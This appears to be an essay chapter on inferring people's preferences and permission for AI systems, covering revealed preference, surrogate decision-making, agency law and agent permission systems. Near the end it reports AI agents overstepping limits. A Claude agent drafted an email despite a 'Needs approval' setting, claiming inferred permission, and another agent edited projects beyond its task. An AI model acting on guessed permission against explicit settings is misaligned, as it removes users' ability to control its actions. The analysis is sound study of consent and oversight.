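Ana's permission for the assistant to study her shopping does not include permission to use what it learns to decide what happens to her. Permission to learn raises much the same questions about scope as training does. Permission to act on the result is harder to presume, because the developer has to infer what Ana allows next from a record of her past choices.

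### Turning choices into numbers

Revealed preferences are the preferences that economists infer from people's choices. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s so that economists could study demand without guessing what went on in buyers' heads. If rye and white bread cost the same and Ana takes the rye, she reveals that she prefers it.

Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so machine learning researchers use models of choice that allow for error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β*u*). Here *u* is the option's value to the person, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values. If β is zero, she picks at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always picking the option she values most. Developers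 use the same formula to learn from ratings, by treating "this answer is better than that one" as a choice between the two.

Suppose the assistant also offers Ana something to watch while she cooks, always a choice between a documentary and an outrage clip, a short video meant to make viewers angry. She opens the clip 70% of the time and the documentary 30%. If Δ*u* is how much more the clip is worth to her than the documentary, the model gives

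exp(βΔ*u*) = 0.7 / 0.3, so βΔ*u* = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Ana's choices determine only this product. If β is 1, the clip is worth 0.85 more to her, and if β is 2, about 0.42 more. β could even be negative, which would mean she tends to choose what she values less.

The same figure also fits people with opposite values. With β at 1, suppose two viewers both open the clip 70% of the time. One values the clip 0.85 more than the documentary. The other values the documentary 0.5 more, but temptation adds 1.35 to the clip's pull. Since −0.5 + 1.35 = 0.85, she opens the clip just as often. An assistant that responds by offering more clips serves the first viewer but makes the second worse off.

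Watching the two viewers for another ten thousand evenings would make the 70% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help us tell them apart. Having them choose a day ahead, when the clip isn't in front of them, might help. The tempted viewer would then pick the documentary about 62% of the time, while the other would still usually pick the clip. But this reveals temptation only if we assume that people's advance choices are closer to their values. Someone could reply that the viewer who plans to watch the documentary does so because it flatters her, and that she really likes the clips.

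### Why more data does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. To explain the policy, the observer needs a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each situation a value, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The explanation fits if *p*(*R*) equals the policy. Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the explanation fit. The proof takes one line, because we can always pick a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is.

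Scientists with too many hypotheses usually favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by that measure the simplest explanations of Ana's choices are the ones that cause trouble.

| What Ana values, on this explanation | How she chooses |
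|---|---|
| Nothing. Every action is worth 0. | She does what she does regardless of value. |
| Whatever she does, at the moment she does it | She always takes the action with the highest immediate value. |
| Anything except what she does | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate value. |
| The opposite of what she really values | Her real way of choosing, reversed, so that the two reversals cancel out |

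The first three explanations are about as short as any explanation of Ana's behaviour can be, since each adds only a little code to a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would also have to include how strong each of her biases is and when it affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it. The fourth explanation is about as short as the sensible one, so we cannot even use simplicity to tell whether Ana wants something or wants to avoid it. These lengths depend somewhat on the programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume is a reasonable one.

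Acting on such an inference risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, without further assumptions, no way of helping a person is safe. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we rule out the possibility that Ana hates everything she does by using normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. People often agree on such judgments, so they must share some of these assumptions, but they can't have learned them from observing behaviour alone.

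Most researchers who have replied to the theorem accept it and try to supply good assumptions. Some write particular biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer preferences and biases together, but this works only for the biases they thought of. Others try to learn what the biases are. One such method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts from the assumption that people are nearly reliable and is then adjusted to fit their systematic errors.

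Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. This would explain many mistakes as shortcuts and give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. On this assumption, Ana's holiday plans are better evidence of her values than what she taps on while the onions are burning. The idea seems right for many everyday errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered it and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. It also fits badly with some considered decisions, since people can deliberate for weeks and still choose what their parents would approve of.

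The observer could instead ask Ana what she values. Strictly, the theorem covers this too, because her answers are part of her behaviour, and the observer must assume that she is sincere and knows herself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Asking people lets them give or refuse consent, which even accurate inference about their preferences cannot do. If Ana tells the assistant to stop showing her clips, her words may be poor evidence of her values, but they are still a refusal. The developer can know that she has refused without knowing whether the clips tempt, bore or delight her.

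### What Twitter users opened and what they wanted

Many online services rank content by revealed preference. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether a user would repost it, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this ranking gave people tweets they said they wanted.

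The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

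The results below compare the tweets the algorithm chose with the most recent tweets. Differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small.

| Participants' answers | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like these, political tweets | −0.18 |
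| Anger expressed by the writer, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the writer, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, the engagement ranking did very slightly better than showing the latest tweets, though it did worse for political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so anyone relying on revealed preference would conclude that people preferred it.

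The audit undermines a developer's claim that users must want what they engage with, since the algorithm chose political tweets that participants were less likely to say they wanted. But it doesn't show that the survey answers were right and the engagement misleading. Participants may have wanted to seem high-minded, or grown tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

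Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by the participants' answers. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan, mainly because this ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. People's stated preferences may be better for them than their clicks, but still not be preferences they would defend on reflection. The sample was small, though, at about twenty tweets per person, and some users might have welcomed polite opponents if there had been any to choose from.

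Researchers have proposed ways to combine the two kinds of evidence. In one earlier method by Milli and others, lingering on a post counts only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. Another method looks at whether people come back to the service later, assuming that they return to what they value. This may help with some temptations, but people also return to things they are addicted to, as smokers do to cigarettes.

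### From "chose" to "permits"

Suppose Ana orders a frozen pizza most Fridays, and the assistant starts adding one to her basket each week without asking. To justify this from her past orders, the developer has to make three inferences.

| Step | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| She chose pizza, so she prefers it. | She knew her options, could have taken them, and was not choosing by mistake. | The shop had run out of the fish she wanted. |
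| She prefers pizza, so she endorses that preference. | She would stand by it on reflection. | She wishes she had the energy to cook on Fridays. |
| She endorses the preference, so she permits the assistant to act on it. | She gave this assistant permission for this kind of action. | She likes choosing her own pizza. |

The second step is easy to miss because "prefers" is ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it can mean being disposed to choose something, liking it, or judging it better all things considered. A purchase log is mostly evidence of what someone is disposed to choose. To establish endorsement, the developer would also need to know something about what Ana thinks of her own habits and, in important matters, about her deep commitments. It would need to know how much it shaped those habits, too. If the assistant has shown her pizza every Friday for a year, her orders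 partly reflect its suggestions. An AI system that aims to satisfy people's current preferences may end up changing them.

The last step is different because it moves from what Ana does to what someone else may do. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) draw on the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp, for whom consent involves being informed and also self-authorization, which means the person has to authorize what happens.

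A recipe app has to put some recipe at the top of the screen, and asking Ana's permission each time it guessed that she would like soup would be absurd. She can instead agree once to an app that learns her tastes and orders its suggestions by them, so a developer need not worry that requiring consent would make ordinary software impossible. Even without that agreement, she probably has no right to have the recipes appear in a particular order.

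Whether Ana has given permission still depends on how the developer uses the inference. If the developer learns that she rarely resists pizza on a Friday, it could show her a quick recipe for it, sell the information to a pizza company, or raise the price on Fridays. All three uses rely on the same accurate estimate of her preferences, but her agreement to personalised recipes covers only the first.

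### Agreement in place of behaviour

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values, want to rely less on what people chose and more on what they would agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach "preferentist" because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of people's values and has the AI system satisfy them. They propose that each system should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. They say a good assistant does not claim certainty about what someone wants, does not assume that preferences in one setting carry over to another, and leaves hard choices to the person it assists.

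They accept preference learning in some settings. When people buy groceries, they usually know how to weigh price against quality, so a single score may represent their preferences well enough. They also think that much current training already follows standards rather than preferences, whatever developers call it. People who rate a chatbot's answers mostly assess whether each answer is helpful or harmless, which is a judgment about how well the chatbot does its job.

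One example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues shows why it matters whose agreement counts. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The company then knows what users would like, but the copyright holders have a claim too, and the researchers suggest that we might give them a veto.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends this criticism to institutions and proposes aligning them together with AI using "thick models of value". A thick concept, such as health or beauty, both describes and praises something, whereas "preferred" only ranks it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that methods for training language models on human preferences still treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

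Where people have not agreed on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let AI systems follow standards that people would agree on. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) works out how a system might do this. Contractualism is the view that we should act on terms that the people affected would agree to. Ideally they would all meet and negotiate, but this is usually too slow, so Levine and colleagues propose faster substitutes, such as applying a familiar rule or simulating the negotiation.

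They suggest scoring an arrangement by the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. If two people gain 4 each, the score is 16. If one gains 9 and the other 1, the score is only 9, even though the total gain is larger. An arrangement from which someone gains nothing scores zero. The AI system should choose the method *m* that maximizes

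E[ ∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ) ],

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain from it, and *C* is the cost of using the method. E means the expected value, since the system is uncertain about people's gains. A long simulated negotiation is worthwhile only if it improves the result by more than it costs.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 short stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In the 120 hard cases, breaking it would do minor harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In one scenario, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot contact. Four language models judged the stories, and they did poorly on the hard cases when told to apply rules. They got nearly everything right when told to simulate a bargain, but produced the longest answers. When told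 to choose whichever method suited the case, they were usually accurate and used less computation than when they simulated a bargain every time.

"Right" here means matching the researchers' labels, and in every hard case the label was to break the rule. They reasoned that the owner would consent because he stood to gain, "thus waiving their property rights". For simulated bargaining, they instructed the model to consider "What would each person consent to if they were actually consulted?" and to disregard other ideas about morality. The high scores therefore show that language models can carry out contractualist reasoning when told to, but not that the owner of the file waived anything. He is in the same position as the colleague who would have lent his book, but is harder to reach.

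The agent may still be justified in opening the file, because the owner benefits, the harm is slight and nobody can ask him. If he could answer an email, the agent should send one. Levine and colleagues also say that some situations call for real negotiation.

In another of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone near a New Year's Eve party has agreed to let it run late, so enforcing the rule would protect nobody. An AI system that learned of this agreement would have good reason to recommend an exception. If it had only simulated the neighbours, it might have missed that one of them has a new baby. Simulated agreement is more useful for writing the noise rule itself because, as Stark argued, hypothetical consent may help justify a rule even though it doesn't give anyone's permission.

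### Asking a simulation

A language model can also imitate a particular person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then gave a language model information about each person, but not the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would.

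For 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were as follows.

| Method | Agreement with the person's own first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
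| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. These results are impressive, given that people themselves answered about one question in five differently after two weeks. Researchers sometimes report accuracy as a share of this self-consistency. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives 85% for interview-based simulations, and by the same measure the best simulation based on interviews and surveys here would score about 92%. But predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%, so the percentages make the simulations seem more tailored to individuals than they are.

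The simulations did worse when money was at stake. In economic games, such as deciding how much to share with someone else, the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions over guessing the average choice for everyone. The average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempts. Agreeing to give up control of one's data resembles answering a survey question, but it has consequences, so simulations that predict opinions accurately may not predict consent as well.

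Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers who normally interview humans. Each recreated an interview from a recent project with a language model playing the participant. At first they were surprised at how familiar the stories sounded, but after several exchanges they noticed that the model rarely objected to a question. One researcher had assumed that delivery and ride-hailing apps tell drivers very little. Some real drivers had told her she was wrong, but the model accepted her assumption. Another researcher recalled a gig worker who clearly knew more about a sensitive practice but did not want to discuss it, whereas a model playing him might have answered.

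The study is small, and a short description of an invented participant gives a model much less information than a two-hour interview. Park and colleagues' best simulations matched the real person more often than they matched a demographic stereotype, which addresses part of the criticism. Future models may also learn to predict when someone would object or refuse to answer. But the reluctant worker's silence mattered because it stopped the interviewer from learning something the worker wanted to keep private, and a simulated refusal protects him only if the researchers decide to respect it.

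Simulating Ana's answer therefore gives the developer an estimate of what she would say, not an answer from her. The estimate could still be useful, for example to find out which terms are likely to offend people before offering them, or to decide which customers to ask first.

Participants in Park and colleagues' study consented to academic research only, and Stanford University, which holds the data, may not use the data for anything else. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. Suppose a simulation correctly predicted that the woman it imitates would happily let the company use her interview. The company would still have to ask her, because a correct prediction would not change the terms she agreed to.

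## AI agents that act on predicted permission

An AI agent that acts on a prediction of what Ana would permit can spend her money or bind her to a contract, whereas a company that simulates her opinions only learns something about her. Suppose an agent does Ana's weekly grocery shopping. The store has run out of her usual flour, asks for her phone number for the delivery and has new terms for her to accept. Ana has given no instructions about any of this, so the agent predicts what she would say and acts on that prediction.

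People have long had to make decisions for others without complete instructions. Agency law covers those who act for others in business, and medicine has a standard for relatives who decide for patients.

### What an agent may do in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of US law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. An agent with authority to make a contract can bind the principal as if she had made it herself.

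Suppose Ana asks her cousin to do her shopping. His authority could be of three kinds.

| Kind of authority | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | What Ana tells him to do | She asks him to buy flour. |
| Implied | What her instructions or past conduct reasonably suggest to him | He pays for delivery because the sack is too heavy to carry. |
| Apparent | What her words or conduct reasonably suggest to the shop | She has told the shop that he handles her orders. |

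Express and implied authority are both forms of actual authority. An agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to do so, and this belief accords with her "manifestations", meaning what she has said or done to convey her wishes. A developer therefore can't use this rule to justify an AI agent that acts only on predictions of what someone wants. A gardener whose client has only ever asked him to mow the lawn can't order a pond at her expense, even if he correctly guesses that she would love one. She can ratify the order afterwards, but she is then bound only because she accepted it.

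Implied authority covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the job. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of a driver taking a package across the country, who may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but not sell a house.

Apparent authority protects third parties who deal with an agent. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that it depends on what the third party reasonably believes, and that the belief must be traceable to the principal. If Ana privately tells her cousin to spend no more than €50 and he spends €80, the shop may be able to hold her to the purchase, even though she did not agree to it, because she led the shop to believe that he could order for her.

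Past conduct can also create authority. In 1986 the elders of a Kentucky church hired a member, Bill Hogan, to paint the building. They decided that if Hogan needed help, it should come from another member, Gary Petty. An elder discussed Petty with Hogan but said Petty was hard to reach, and never told Hogan he had to hire him. The church had let Hogan bring in his brother Sam on earlier jobs, so Hogan brought him in again. Half an hour after starting work, Sam fell from a ladder and broke his arm.

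In *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (1990), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky held that Bill, who was painting the inside of a church, had authority to hire Sam on the church's behalf. Sam's claim for workers' compensation depended on that authority. One person could not paint the whole interior, the church had let Bill hire help before, and nobody had told him that this had changed. The court called similar past practice "one of the most important factors" in deciding whether he had authority.

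A developer could cite this case if Ana's agent has accepted substitutes before. If she saw them on her receipts, knew how to stop them and let them continue, she did much the same as the church, which had let Hogan use the power in dispute. But if the elders had only bought paint themselves every spring for ten years, that would not have authorized anyone to buy it for them. Ana's Friday pizzas likewise show only what she buys for herself, and the developer needs evidence of what she lets the agent buy.

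Prediction has a clearer role in ending an agent's authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, actual authority ends when circumstances change in a way that should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Suppose Ana asks her cousin to buy steak for a party, and he then hears that all the guests have cancelled. He should not buy it, even though she hasn't told him to stop. An agent's prediction that the principal would object can therefore be enough to require it to stop, although predicting approval does not by itself authorize it to act.

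These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. A court might instead treat the software as a tool and its click as Ana's own. That could leave her worse off than if she had sent her cousin, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

### Deciding for patients

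When a patient can no longer make decisions, a relative or another surrogate usually makes them. In many countries the surrogate should follow substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question (what the patient would have chosen if she could) and a moral claim (that others should act on the answer). The answer matters because there is often no single best treatment. As *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out, the choice then depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

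Patients can write down their wishes in an advance directive. Most don't, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that directives often don't cover the patient's actual situation. So surrogates have to predict what the patient would want, and they are not very good at it.

Researchers test surrogates with imaginary scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke. Patients say what treatment they would want, and surrogates separately predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* notes that surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than relatives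 assigned by law.

Talking about treatment beforehand also didn't significantly improve surrogates' accuracy in that review. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. The evidence is mixed, though. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% and includes a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

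High accuracy can also hide a failure to identify people who differ from the majority. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports how well surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 patients said they would want the drug, so answering yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

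Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce if both sides kept giving yes and no at the same rates:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These surrogates knew what most patients want, but they could rarely tell when their own relative was an exception.

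*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the patient preference predictor, a statistical model that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. The model would then base its estimate for a patient on the answers of people like her. Rid and Wendler expected its estimates for an average person to be at least as accurate as those of surrogates.

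Critics object that predicting a patient's choices from traits such as age threatens her autonomy. They argue that her treatment should reflect her own values, and that a correlation between age and refusing a ventilator doesn't explain why she in particular would refuse one. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that would adapt a language model to the patient's own writing, including her social media posts.

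*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states an objection to the personalized version in its title. One version of the objection is that if Ana has written clearly about ventilators, her family can read what she wrote, and if she has only written about plum cake, the model has little to learn from. A defender could reply that values are often scattered across thousands of messages that no grieving relative will read. Researchers can test whether a model can find them there.

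People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. Even a perfect model of what Ana wanted last year could therefore be wrong about what she wants today. Relatives face this problem as much as software does.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of such predictors. But many thought the surrogate should decide how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny patients expensive care. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

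A preference predictor for patients advises a surrogate, who can ignore it. When an agent predicts Ana's permission and immediately acts on it, nobody has the chance to reject the prediction first. Unlike an unconscious patient, Ana could nearly always review the prediction herself.

### Predicting what people will share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as shopping, travel and taxes, choosing from four answers: always share, share but ask me next time, don't share but ask me next time, and never share.

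The system gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. It also uses collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's decisions from those of people who have answered similarly. Together, the two methods predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

When the system had none of the person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%. A program that shared everything would have scored 69.3%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data were to share. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised the system's accuracy to 77.7%. Knowing someone's age and general views on privacy was therefore of little use until the system had seen some of their choices.

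The researchers also left out of the test every request for which participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. These made up about 55% of requests on average, while participants chose "always" for about 34% and "never" for about 11%. An agent might correctly predict that Ana would say yes today and still ignore her request to decide each time. She would mind that, like the colleague who would lend his book but minds people taking it without asking.

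### Three wrong decisions a day

Suppose Ana's agent receives 20 requests for data a day and decides them all with 85.1% accuracy. It will get about three wrong each day. Whether this is tolerable depends on the kind of error. The agent might refuse a request Ana would have allowed, so that perhaps her delivery is late, or it might share something she wanted to keep private.

Wu and colleagues' system wrongly withheld in 14.8% of the cases where people would have shared, and wrongly shared in 15.2% of the cases where they would have refused. The number of mistakes of each kind depends on how often Ana would say yes. The table shows the number to expect if Ana is as willing to share as the participants, and if she would allow only five requests in 20, assuming the error rates stay the same.

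| Per 20 requests | As willing as the participants | More private |
|---|---|---|
| Requests she would allow | 13.9 | 5 |
| Requests she would refuse | 6.1 | 15 |
| Wrongful withholding | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Wrongful sharing | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The agent makes about three mistakes a day whether Ana is private or more willing to share. But a private Ana suffers more than twice as many wrongful disclosures, and she minds them more. Even a more willing Ana would have about 340 wrongful disclosures a year.

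Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy on the 25.9% of requests where the system is confident. If the agent decided only those and left the rest to Ana, it would handle about five of her 20 daily requests, make a mistake roughly every three or four days, and still interrupt her 15 times a day. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it would spare her far fewer prompts than a system that decides everything.

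Accuracy varies by person and by type of data. The system made no mistakes for about one participant in eight, but it was right only 49% of the time for one whose choices varied a lot between areas of life. It predicted every decision about hobbies and fitness goals correctly. For payment details it was right 59.1% of the time, mostly because it withheld information people would have shared. An agent with this bias would protect a user's card number but often fail to make purchases the user would have allowed.

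Some of the past choices the system learns from also rested on mistakes about what data a task needed. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers included data that the task did not require. Participants also said which data they thought each task needed. When they wrongly thought a task needed the extra data, they shared it about 78% of the time and chose "always" about 30% of the time, even though every question included a warning that the agent might ask for too much.

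The 85.1% measures agreement with participants' answers, so even a system with a perfect score would repeat their mistakes. The tasks were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their real passport numbers. But if Ana shares her date of birth with a bakery because she wrongly thinks the order requires it, her yes is weak evidence that she would share it if she knew it was optional. If the agent led her to think it was required, her yes has the same defect as the consent of Hyams's farmers, who bought seed without knowing what it would do to their soil.

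### What agents do about permission now

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users control agents, and tested five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Five of the proposals don't ask users for rules and instead predict what to allow from the user's request and its context. Wu and colleagues' system differs by learning from earlier permission decisions.

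Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. Two others update their rules from the user's choices and give her no way to prevent or undo this. Michael and Roesner criticise them for presuming that a single decision holds in all future circumstances. Bill Hogan's authority to hire his brother also came from earlier jobs, but the elders could have ended it with one sentence.

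The commercial products mostly let users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a language model, which they could not always see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that required permission. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, did not let users withdraw access to a folder during the session in which they granted it.

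The Claude chatbot let users set each action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. When researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times and told Anthropic about it in July.

In Claude's defence, the researchers had asked it for an email, and a human assistant given that job would have had implied authority to write a draft, since drafting is a normal part of it. A draft is also harmless until someone sends it. But the user had chosen a setting under which the agent should ask first. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions, and the user's request for an email does not cancel the instruction about approval. If an agent can infer permission despite that setting,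 the user cannot insist on being asked.

Predictions can also make an agent more cautious. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email that resembled a common attack, it refused on safety grounds. The refusal might annoy a user who wanted the email sent, but it would not exceed the permissions she had given.

### Putting the permission in writing

Ana could avoid much of this guesswork by stating what her agent may do in a form that others can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with existing login technology. Ana first proves her identity to a provider, as she does when signing in to a website with her email account. She then registers her agent there and signs a delegation token, a digital document that identifies both of them and authorizes the agent to act for her. The token can list limits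 on what the agent may do, and it should specify when the permission expires or how Ana can cancel it.

A shop can check the token before accepting an order, so there is less need for apparent authority because the shop doesn't have to guess whether Ana authorized the agent. The check also gives Ana some protection if the agent misbehaves. If the token allows €80 a week at one supermarket, the supermarket can reject an order for €300, whatever the agent has inferred about her tastes.

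Few people want to write formal rules. South and colleagues suggest that a user could describe the limits in everyday language, have a language model translate them into such rules, and check the result. Ana might write that the agent may read her recipe folders but not her bank statements. Once she approves the translation, ordinary software can enforce it, even if someone tricks the agent into trying to open the statements.

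Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that such tokens are fixed once issued, while an agent's situation keeps changing. They model delegation on a contract, with conditions the system checks each time the agent acts. An agent that hands part of its job to another agent can pass on only a narrower permission than its own. If Ana's agent may spend €80 on groceries, it could let a delivery agent spend €5 on a courier, but not €100 on wine.

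A token shows that Ana granted a permission, but not everything she meant by it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its technical permissions allowed but the task didn't include. Similarly, a spending limit of €80 would let an agent buy €80 worth of saffron, even though Ana may not have wanted that.

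Writing rules in advance may also protect people less than one would hope. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested such rules with 113 participants who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that users' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Users had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running, so the study gives little support to the idea that asking people more often would solve the problem.

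### Agreeing to be predicted

People get tired of repeated permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who was at first "concerned about the permission quite a bit" but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were in a rush. Someone who approves a request without reading it has agreed in form only. A prediction based on several of her careful decisions may well be closer to what she wants than a thoughtless click.

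A defender of predicted permission can add a stronger argument, which is that Ana can expressly authorize the agent to act on its best guess. Suppose Ana tells a friend at a restaurant, "Order for me, you know what I like", and he orders the fish when she would have preferred the lamb. He was wrong about her preference, but he had her permission to order the fish because she had asked him to use his judgment. Likewise, if Ana has authorized her agent to guess, at least some of its three daily mistakes are poor service and not violations of her consent.

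This defence succeeds if Ana has given such an authorization. Relying on predictions then respects her say, because she chose how these decisions would be made, and many people would reasonably prefer that to answering 20 questions a day. The defence also works in medicine, where a person could sign a statement asking her doctors to consult a predictor if she loses capacity. But the permission then comes from what Ana told the agent, and the prediction only determines how the agent uses it.

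For the same reason, an agent cannot obtain this authorization by predicting that the user would give it. Suppose Ana has approved the last fifty requests within a second of seeing them. If the agent infers that she would like it to stop asking, it is again guessing about permission without authorization. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, habit or a deadline, so developers should not take them as evidence that the user wants the system to decide for her in future. The agent could use the pattern as a reason to ask once, "Shall I handle delivery details from now on?" A box the developer has ticked in advance would not count as authorization, for the reasons that apply to other defaults.

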